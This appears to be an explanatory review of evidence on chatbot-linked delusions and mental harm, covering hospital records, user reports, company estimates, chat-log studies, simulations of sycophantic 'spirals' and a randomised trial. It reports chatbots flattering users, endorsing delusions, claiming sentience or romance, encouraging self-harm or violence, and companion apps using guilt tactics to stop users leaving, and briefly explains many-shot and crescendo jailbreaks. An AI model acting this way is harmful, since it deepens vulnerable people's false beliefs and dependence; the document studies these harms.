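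Bergson and colleagues could find a case only if a clinician or patient had brought up chatbots and someone had written it down, so 28 is probably an undercount. But their rating system has not been clinically validated, and Vanderbilt may not be typical. Psychiatric News reports that the team turned to the records after its clinicians noticed more patients with AI-related delusions. In Boston, John Torous told Harvard Gazette that he expected a wave of patients after reading about AI psychosis in the press, but it never came. Both impressions could be accurate, because 28 cases in 40 months is fewer than one a month across a large medical centre, so many individual psychiatrists would see none.

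### Did GPT-4o's release bring more cases?

Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. An early version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, stated in its interpretation of the findings that most patients had presented "following the release of the more sycophantic GPT-4o". In the published version, Bergson and colleagues still link the timing to the model's sycophancy but add that their design cannot establish causation.

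Roughly 23 of the study's 40 months, or about 57%, came after the release. If the 28 cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have fallen in that period. 24 or more would fall there by luck only about once in 800 times, so chance is a poor explanation.

But an even spread is not a realistic comparison, because ChatGPT use grew over the study period. The period began the day after ChatGPT's public launch, when hardly anyone used it, and by late 2025 ChatGPT had more than 800 million users a week. If use grew in a straight line from zero and the risk to each user never changed, the first 43% of the period, before GPT-4o's release, would contain only 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18%, of all use. The other 82% of use would fall after the release, and so would about 23 of the 28 cases, compared with the 24 that actually did.

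That estimate is rough because use did not grow at a steady rate, but it shows that rising use could account for nearly the whole pattern without any change in the model. The notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, so a patient who fell ill after May 2024 may have used another product. Doctors were also more likely to ask about chatbots once the press had covered the subject. GPT-4o may well have been more dangerous than other models, but the Vanderbilt dates are very weak evidence for it. A stronger test would check whether the 17 harmless cases also clustered after May 2024. If they did, growth in use would be the more likely cause.

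### The Danish records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University did an earlier study of the same kind on 53,974 patients of the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. They searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings, and found them in 126 patients' records. For 38 of these patients, the notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

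The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, about five times the Vanderbilt rate. Most of the difference is because the Danish team counted every kind of mental harm, while Bergson and colleagues counted only psychosis at Vanderbilt. Delusions accounted for 11 of the Danish cases, or 0.02% of the total. The Danish notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness.

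Fortune (2026) quotes Østergaard as saying the results support his hypothesis that chatbots can have "significant negative consequences for people with mental illness". The published article was more guarded. It stressed that the numbers do not give a rate of harm, because doctors had not asked patients systematically about chatbots, and that the notes could not show what would have happened without a chatbot.

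### Accounts from users and their families

People who never reach a psychiatric clinic do not appear in hospital records. Some of them contacted the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that the group collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90.

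Raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports, and the chatbot had endorsed the belief in about half of those. Of all the reports, more than half mentioned social isolation, a third mentioned a broken relationship, a sixth mentioned a lost job, and four reports described a death by suicide.

These reports help describe the harm but can't be used to estimate how common it is. Everyone who filled in the form already believed that a chatbot had caused harm. People who had used one heavily without harm had no reason to visit the site, and people who were still delusional would probably not have reported it themselves. Morrin and colleagues had no medical records to check the accounts against, and they describe their findings as an early signal.

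The reports also do not establish how many of these people were well beforehand. Across the whole sample, 32% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis and 6% a psychotic disorder. Any psychiatric diagnosis was mentioned by 55% of people writing about themselves but only 9% of those writing about someone else, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses. This lowers the overall average, which is therefore weak evidence that most of these people had been healthy.

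The raters also suspected a first appearance of mental illness in 45% of the reports, but this was one of the judgements on which they agreed least. Their kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.35 for this judgement and 0.80 for lost sleep. Lost sleep appeared in 16% of the reports, and the true share could be higher because the form for relatives had no question about that either.

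Most of the 86 reports that gave a start date for the harm put it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI introduced memory across chats and acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. The timing suggests a connection, and it matches these changes more closely than it matches GPT-4o's original release. But the reporting form went online in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report recent events. Morrin and colleagues note that growth in use could also explain the cluster.

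Only 13 of the 185 reports concerned someone under 18. At Vanderbilt, the youngest patient whose psychosis had worsened was 17. Neither sample was designed to find children, but clinicians have learned about delusions linked to chatbots mostly from adult cases. The concern about younger teenagers rests more on cases of suicide and emotional reliance, such as those of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine.

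### What the companies have counted

Companies can look for signs of trouble in conversations with far more people than any hospital sees. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

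Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with indicators of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. Some users belong to more than one group, so these figures can't be added together. By February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. The same shares would then give 630,000 people in the first group and 1.35 million in each of the other two, but OpenAI had since changed its models and warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

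OpenAI also acknowledges that a system able to find most of the worrying conversations will flag some harmless ones. When a condition is rare, these false positives can outnumber the real cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It would report 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, of whom only 160,000 would be real cases. The system could just as easily miss real cases, since a deluded person may never mention the delusion to ChatGPT, or may write about it in a way that looks like fiction.

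Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic counted conversations rather than people. They had language models rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, and did not read users' messages themselves. One measure was "reality distortion potential", the chance that a conversation leads the user to false beliefs. The models rated about 0.076% of conversations as severe, a level that covers both replies that confirm a delusion, such as agreeing that a government plot exists, and replies that supply invented information. In one recurring pattern, Claude treated everyday coincidences as proof that the user was under surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

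The researchers also found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, in 0.048% of conversations. This search included conversations at the moderate level, so the 0.048% is not a subset of the 0.076%. They regard the figure as a minimum, since someone who acts on a false belief may never come back to tell Claude. However, acting on a false belief does not necessarily cause lasting harm.

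Severe vulnerability was more common, appearing in roughly one conversation in 300. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions, and the more often there were signs that it had done so. This is some of the best large-scale evidence that vulnerability matters, but the same model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript. A user's obvious distress could have led it to rate Claude's replies more harshly.

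Risk also varies by topic, which averages over all conversations don't show. Software development made up about 40% of the sample, and fewer than 1% of those conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. This assumes that people use the chatbot as they use Claude. The numbers could be higher for a chatbot used less for programming and more for personal conversation.

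### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

| Source | Who or what it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in one week | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | Claude conversations in one week | 0.076% |
| Aarhus University | Patients with any mental harm possibly linked to a chatbot | Psychiatric patients over 33 months | 0.07% |
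| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen | Mental health patients over 40 months | 0.013% |

Three of the four shares are close to 0.07%, but this is a coincidence. A share of conversations isn't comparable with a share of people, because one user can have dozens of conversations in a week. A share measured over a week also isn't comparable with one measured over three years. If the same 560,000 ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the total for a year would be 560,000, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 29 million. The actual total must be somewhere in that range, but it can't be determined from OpenAI's weekly figure.

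Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's figures, which also include an estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The numbers are close, but the first is a share of patients and the second a share of messages. The Vanderbilt total includes only people who became ill enough to see a clinician at that centre, were diagnosed with psychosis, had chatbot use recorded in their notes, and were judged to have got worse because of that use. OpenAI counts users who write something that looks like psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT made it worse.

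Neither rate shows that chatbots cause harm. Far more than 0.07% of people live with a psychotic or bipolar disorder, so hundreds of thousands of them would write to ChatGPT in any week even if it had no effect on their health. The Vanderbilt raters judged the chatbot's effect, but they relied on a clinician's notes and could not know how the patient would have fared without the chatbot. Evidence about cause has to come from trials and from studies that follow people over time. Whether a total of this size could count as severe when the harm happens to one person at a time is a separate question.

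### How many people are exposed

Calculating the risk from a count of cases also requires the number of people exposed, and nobody has a good estimate of that for psychiatric patients. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a 2026 study at a German university clinic, cites surveys of the general public or existing chatbot users in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents had used chatbots for their mental health. The study found hardly any equivalent figures for patients. If only a tenth of the Vanderbilt patients had ever used a chatbot, the rate among those exposed would be ten times the published rate.

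More is known about young people. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Of these teenagers, 64% had used a chatbot and about three in ten used one daily. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Among American adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), so young adults may be more exposed than teenagers.

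Other surveys put teenagers' personal use higher. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a national survey by the Rithm Project in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for personal and relational support. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or nearly a third of all the children surveyed.

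Much of the difference between the surveys' results probably comes from how they worded their questions. A child who complains to ChatGPT about a teacher has discussed a personal problem but might not call it emotional support. The surveys also differ in date and in the ages covered, so they don't show that the share rose from 12% to a third in six months.

In the Common Sense Media survey, a quarter of the children who had talked to AI about their feelings said it sometimes understood them better than most people did. Among daily users, 42% said they would find it very or somewhat hard to go without AI for a month, but that could reflect use for homework as easily as emotional attachment. Only 35% of all the children knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. These answers suggest possible emotional reliance and misplaced trust, but they do not measure lasting damage.

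In the same survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media suggests that lonely children may turn to AI for support, or that relying on AI may displace healthier ways of coping. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital found a similar link in a much larger survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who treated it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if the other 7% had all used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of those who had.

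## How a long conversation can deepen a crisis

Conversations that end in delusion often begin with ordinary tasks. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, started using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice, according to Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Many researchers call this a delusional spiral, in which the user and chatbot strengthen a false belief exchange by exchange. Some of the steps are visible in chat logs, but researchers have to infer those that happen in the user's mind.

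### The steps of a spiral

A spiral starts when the user voices a doubtful idea and the chatbot agrees and adds to it. Chat logs record this step. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who later killed his mother and himself, asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites press reports that ChatGPT agreed the receipt needed "a full forensic-textual glyph analysis". ChatGPT then claimed to find references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. Besides agreeing with the suspicion he already had, it gave him new things to fear, drawn from his own life.

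The user then takes the reply as independent confirmation. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the reply comes across as the confident, objective view of a knowledgeable companion, although it depends heavily on what the user has typed. This step is an inference, because a transcript can't show what someone believes. Experiments reviewed by Augustin and colleagues support it indirectly. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers even when the answers were no more accurate, and people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. But those experiments did not study people forming delusions.

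As users become more confident in a belief, they state it more boldly. "I wonder if my phone is tapped" becomes "I know they are listening", though the chat log doesn't show whether the user fully means it. The bolder wording may also draw more agreement from the chatbot. Augustin and colleagues cite research in which models were more sycophantic when users stated a belief with greater certainty and in the first person.

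The software carries all this into the next turn through the context window and, in many products, into the next chat through stored memory. This step is certain because it is how the products work. Some users also carry it over by hand. One user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into a series of new conversations.

A chatbot that claims to be sentient or to feel affection could speed up the process. Someone who thinks of it as a conscious friend has a reason to trust it and may feel disloyal checking its claims with anyone else. The evidence for this is limited. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general knowledge questions in which people's beliefs shifted more when they thought the chatbot was intelligent. Perceived consciousness predicted these shifts less well than perceived intelligence.

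A chatbot's constant availability can also deepen a crisis. A friend eventually gets tired or worried and ends the conversation, but a chatbot can go on indefinitely. Augustin and colleagues mention a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking to one. Talking that much is likely to cut into sleep and time with other people.

Isolation cuts users off from the people most likely to challenge a delusion. When Soelberg's mother got angry because he had switched off a shared printer, ChatGPT reportedly suggested that her reaction fitted "someone protecting a surveillance asset", which made her anger seem like evidence of a plot. Accounts of delusional spirals seldom show whether the isolation or the delusion came first.

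### What the logs of 19 users contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on real spirals. It draws on the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose relatives had reported it. The volunteers came through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages.

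The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a romantic statement or a suicidal thought. A language model then scored how well each code fitted every message, using the three messages before it as context. To check the results, human raters coded 560 messages. The model matched the majority of raters 78% of the time, but its accuracy varied greatly between codes.

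| What the chatbot's message did | Average share of a user's chatbot messages | Flagged messages that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarised what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
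| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |

Moore and colleagues say in one passage that over 70% of chatbot messages had at least one mark of sycophancy, and in another that over 80% did. Neither figure reliably shows how often the chatbots flattered or misled people, because the category includes simple encouragement and summaries of the user's own words. When raters checked a sample of messages flagged for grand significance, they also rejected most of the flags. The figures for sentience and romance are more reliable, although each check covered only 20 messages.

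Every user at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the 19 logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. All the logs contained expressions of romantic interest, and 15 users sent at least five such messages. One user grew attached to a character while writing a screenplay and fell in love with the chatbot after it produced love letters in the character's voice. Another cited articles and friends' opinions to argue that the chatbot was not sentient, but it dismissed them and persuaded the user that the supposed discovery of its sentience had put them in danger.

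When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a romantic message from either side, the conversation continued for more than twice as many messages, on average, as it did after other messages at the same relative point. After a claim of sentience, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer.

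These patterns do not show that one message caused the next. Romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations, so one will often follow another whatever the chatbot does. A user who is already absorbed may also talk for longer and draw out more declarations of love from the chatbot.

The logs also contained 69 messages about suicide or self-harm, which the researchers checked by hand. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and it encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Users voiced violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 16.7% of these cases. The paper gives two figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33%. All the figures for encouragement are uncertain, because raters confirmed only three of ten messages flagged as assisting self-harm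 and three of ten flagged as assisting violence.

Like the Human Line Project's written reports, these self-selected logs can't show how common spirals are. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Two users wrote or received almost half of all the messages. Of the chats where the model was known, 81% were with GPT-4o. The study also had no comparison group of people who talked with chatbots for just as long and stayed well. Those people's logs might also contain plenty of praise and affection, so without them nobody can tell which features are particular to a spiral.

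### Feedback loops between user and chatbot

Dohnány and colleagues call their explanation "bidirectional belief amplification". The user tends to favour information that fits an existing belief, while the chatbot tends to adapt to the user, so each makes the other's next message more extreme. People with psychosis may be at particular risk because they tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. People with social anxiety may prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them, and so lose chances to test their beliefs on other people.

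*Technological folie à deux* tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. In the published version, each conversation opens with the user wondering whether colleagues left them out of lunch on purpose. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had told the chatbot which of six personalities to adopt, including some that reinforced paranoia, so the set-up partly built in the result. A language model playing a worried person also can't show how a real person would react.

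In June 2026, Augustin and colleagues proposed a related account, the "amplification spiral", in which three chatbot behaviours combine. The first is mirroring the user's words and sentence structure, which can build rapport even when the chatbot does not endorse anything. The second is "hyperpersonalised generation", which means producing new material from the user's own history and ideas, as with Soelberg's receipt. The third is sycophancy. They cite 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o in which the chatbot adapted its language to the user mostly at the start, while users gradually came to write more like the chatbot. There is separate evidence for each behaviour, but Augustin and colleagues present the combined effect only as a hypothesis.

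They also doubt that amplifier and catalyst cases develop in the same way. They suggest comparing the process in a previously healthy person to being drawn into a conspiracy theory or a cult. Their account describes how a spiral might work but does not explain why most heavy users never enter one.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for a feedback loop in the logs of the 19 users. They used a language model to label whether each message endorsed a delusion, then tried to predict each label from the earlier ones. They allowed for the user and the chatbot each influencing both their own later messages and the other's, and estimated how quickly each of these four influences faded.

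Leaving out the chatbot's influence on the user made the predictions significantly worse. A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's replies, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. They raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by nearly half.

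This suggests that sycophancy is only part of the problem. Once a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, it may stay consistent with its earlier replies even if the user starts to have doubts. A model that is less eager to please might still continue a delusional story it helped write.

However, good prediction does not establish cause. If a user's mania worsened over an evening, both sides of the conversation might become more delusional, and the chatbot's messages would then help predict the user's even if they had no effect. Similarly, a topic that lasted 50 messages could make the chatbot appear to influence itself. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment could show whether the messages have an effect, but deliberately leading people into delusions would be unethical.

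### How much an agreement is worth

The step that logs can't show, in which the user takes agreement as confirmation, can be analysed mathematically. Bayes' rule states how far an agreement should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the idea is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false).

Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 1% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99. If the user doubles the odds each time the chatbot agrees, seven agreements raise them to 128 to 99, a probability of about 56%. Doubling the odds would be reasonable with an adviser who agrees with true ideas twice as often as with false ones.

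Now suppose the chatbot agrees 95% of the time when the idea is true and 90% of the time when it is false. Each agreement should multiply the odds that it is true by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Seven agreements multiply them by about 1.46, which justifies only about 1.5% confidence in the idea.

Even 1.5% is probably too high, because the calculation treats the seven agreements as separate pieces of evidence, while in a single chat the later ones partly repeat the first. This chatbot disagrees with 5% of true ideas and 10% of false ones, so a single disagreement would halve the odds that an idea is true, outweighing all seven agreements. The numbers are invented, but they show why Allan Brooks learned so little from ChatGPT's repeated reassurances.

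Chandra and colleagues used simulations to test whether perfect reasoning would protect a user. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule exactly and starts undecided on a question such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot has two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and it reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up.

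The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies the odds she gives to the view it supports by 1.5. Once she has heard 12 more reports for the false view than for the true one, she is more than 99% sure that the false view is correct. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral.

Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot at each level of sycophancy, each lasting 100 rounds. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot. They became significantly more common when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and occurred in half the conversations when all of them were. The sycophantic chatbot supported whatever the user had just said, without aiming to convince her of anything false, so an early lean in either direction grew stronger. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused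 fewer spirals.

Limiting the chatbot to true facts helped but did not solve the problem. When the user voices the false view, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot can choose between two facts, and at least one of them supports the false view 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Most of the facts the user hears can therefore support the false view, even though all of them are true.

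Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. This user spiraled much less often, but at low and moderate levels of sycophancy she still spiraled more often than with an impartial chatbot. At high levels she detected the sycophancy and discounted the replies. She had more trouble detecting it when the chatbot selected true facts than when it made things up, so the truthful chatbot misled her more often.

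If this second user starts undecided and her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, Bayes' rule limits how often she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood to about once in 99 conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered equally likely. The paper's "ideal Bayesians" reach much higher rates, up to half of all conversations, only when they wrongly assume that the chatbot is impartial. Still, an error rate of even one in a thousand would affect many people if hundreds of millions used such a chatbot.

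The simulations show that a user can spiral without thinking carelessly, but not how often real spirals happen this way. The simulated user would change her mind if she heard enough good evidence, so she is overconfident but not deluded in the psychiatric sense. Real people may also use a warning less well than she does. Torres and Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued their conversations.

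### Why safeguards can weaken

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version of ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. This made it poorly suited to a spiral lasting weeks. By 2024, GPT-4o could take in 128,000 tokens (roughly 96,000 words), enough to keep a shared story going.

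Models adapt to patterns in the text they are given, an ability called in-context learning. This lets a chatbot pick up a user's vocabulary and preferences, but a long run of delusional exchanges can also outweigh what the model learned in safety training. Attackers exploit this tendency. In "many-shot jailbreaking", they fill the context window with examples of forbidden replies, and the more examples there are, the more likely the model is to produce another. In a "crescendo" attack, they start with harmless requests and build on the model's own answers until it gives an answer it would normally refuse to give. A long conversation with a deluded user may weaken safeguards in the same way, even though the user isn't trying to defeat them.

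Safety testing can miss the problem because, as Dohnány and colleagues point out, developers may rely on short simulated conversations, whereas real ones can last for days. Models are also less reliable with text unlike their training examples, and such text may include the unusual language of someone in a psychotic or manic episode.

Nicholls and colleagues directly tested the effect of a long conversation history. A researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that the world is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 Instant. The team then gave five models the same 12 worrying messages, preceded by none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116 turns. Each model treated the earlier chatbot replies as its own. Human raters scored the models' answers from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion or advising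 Lee to act on it.

GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Its score for protective behaviour, such as questioning the belief or suggesting outside help, fell from 0.71 to 0.15. When asked about its inner life, it denied being conscious if it had no history, but called itself "an emergent mind" after the full conversation. It also advised Lee to check with his prescriber before stopping his medication, but the same reply supported his delusion by accepting his claim that the drugs dulled his view of the simulation.

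Safeguards do not always weaken in long conversations. Two of the other models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant, became more protective as the history grew, responding to the accumulating signs that the user was losing touch with reality. They often acknowledged the earlier mistakes that the transcript attributed to them, so that a change of course would not feel like a betrayal.

The experiment was small. The researchers almost always collected only one reply to each message at each history length, and all the history came from one invented user. The conversation was about 30,000 tokens long, far shorter than the longest ones in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. But every model received the same text, so the difference between GPT-4o's replies with no history and with 116 turns is good evidence that the history itself changed its behaviour. How such replies would affect a real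 person remains an inference.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

Ending a conversation gives the user a chance to sleep, see other people and think again. Some companion apps discourage users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a GPT model to play a person chatting with characters on apps including Replika, Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz, then examined how the characters answered a goodbye. The manipulative replies fell into six tactics. Some characters suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would miss something. Others implied that being left would hurt them, or asked questions that pressed the user to answer.

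The researchers observed what the apps wrote, but they used simulated users, so they could not observe whether the replies made anyone feel guilty or lose sleep. It is reasonable to infer that such replies keep some people talking, and that this is more dangerous for someone who is manic or has started to believe that the character is alive, but the study did not follow real users to test this.

A chatbot can prolong use even if nobody designed it to. Moore and colleagues note that companies often deny trying to maximise the time people spend with their chatbots. Training on human approval could still favour affectionate replies, and in the 19 logs, affectionate messages were followed by longer conversations. The users in those logs mostly talked to general assistants, so the concern is not limited to companion apps.

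Some users say they find it hard to stop using chatbots. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one of them for people who feel addicted to chatbots. The most common theme was problems with self-control, including dependence, relapse and attempts to cut down. This is unsurprising given the choice of forums, and the posts can't be used to estimate how many users have the same problems.

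## Whether chatbots cause the harm, and whom they help

People who blame a chatbot for harm may mean that it caused an illness, worsened one, failed to interrupt a crisis, or merely featured in one. These claims need different evidence, and some have much better support than others.

### Four claims about cause

If a chatbot caused a person's psychosis, the person would have stayed well without it. Nobody can check this for a single person, so the evidence has to come from comparing groups. Psychosis would have to begin more often among heavy chatbot users than among similar people who use chatbots little or not at all. According to *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, the most direct evidence so far consists of case reports and conceptual papers, including one case of new psychosis after immersive chatbot use. This is too little evidence to show that chatbots cause psychosis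 in people who would otherwise stay well.

The claim that a chatbot worsened an illness is easier to support than the claim that it caused one, because doctors can compare patients with their own earlier state. When doctors suspect a drug of causing a side effect, they often stop the drug and see whether the symptom fades. It would be similar evidence if a patient's delusions grew during heavy chatbot use, eased when the use stopped and returned when it resumed. But a patient who enters hospital may lose access to the chatbot and start medication at about the same time, so recovery doesn't show which change helped. The Vanderbilt and Danish records are better evidence of worsening than of causation, though they depend on what clinicians happened to ask and write down.

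A chat log can partly show whether a chatbot failed to interrupt a crisis. If a user mentions a plan for suicide and the chatbot carries on with the task, it has missed the warning. It is harder to establish whether a better reply would have saved the user, which would require comparing people who received different replies. Whether the chatbot failed also depends on what people can fairly expect of it. They may fairly expect more of a chatbot than of a search engine, which also fails to interrupt crises, because a chatbot can act as a confidant for hours.

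Sometimes a chatbot features in a person's delusions without having caused the illness. This is the most likely explanation if the symptoms began before the chats and the delusion continues unchanged without them. The Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use may be examples.

Press reports are a poor guide to which claim is true. Chung et al. (2026) reviewed media coverage of psychiatric harms linked to generative AI and found that it concentrated on severe outcomes, particularly suicides among young people. They conclude that such reports cannot establish causality.

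The amount of proof needed depends on the decision. In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the chatbot was more likely than not a cause of the injury. Suppose that 10 in 10,000 users would have a crisis in a given year anyway, and that chatbots raise the number to 15. Chatbots would account for a third of the crises, but the odds would be two to one that any one of the 15 users would have had a crisis regardless. A chat log or medical history might change those odds in a particular case. A company considering a safeguard doesn't need to know which five people it would protect, only that it would probably protect some without unacceptable drawbacks.

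### Whether loneliness or heavy use comes first

Lonely and unhappy people have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so many of the heaviest users would be lonely or unhappy even if chatbots did no harm. Researchers call this reverse causation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI, partly because people were looking for company or escape. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found that heavier users of companion chatbots had smaller social networks, but the chatbots may have either displaced friends or filled an existing gap. The paper also found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness.

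Cause and effect can run in both directions for the same person. Loneliness could lead someone to a companion app, and hours on the app could then leave less time for friends. Following people over time helps show which came first. A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about cause, because chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should be alike at the start.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

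OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of extended chatbot use. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a way of communicating with a kind of topic. Participants typed, spoke with a neutral voice, or spoke with a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. They chose their own topics, followed a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or followed a daily impersonal one (such as how history had shaped modern technology).

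Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use (compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life). On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The differences between conditions were small. With daily time held constant, people who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Voice users were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. On the study's 1-to-5 scale for dependence, the coefficients were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the engaging one.

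Holding time spent with the chatbot constant makes the voice result harder to interpret. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for those who typed. If a pleasant voice makes people use the chatbot longer, and longer use makes them more dependent, holding time constant hides part of the voice's effect. Fang and colleagues also found that the advantages of voice disappeared at high levels of use.

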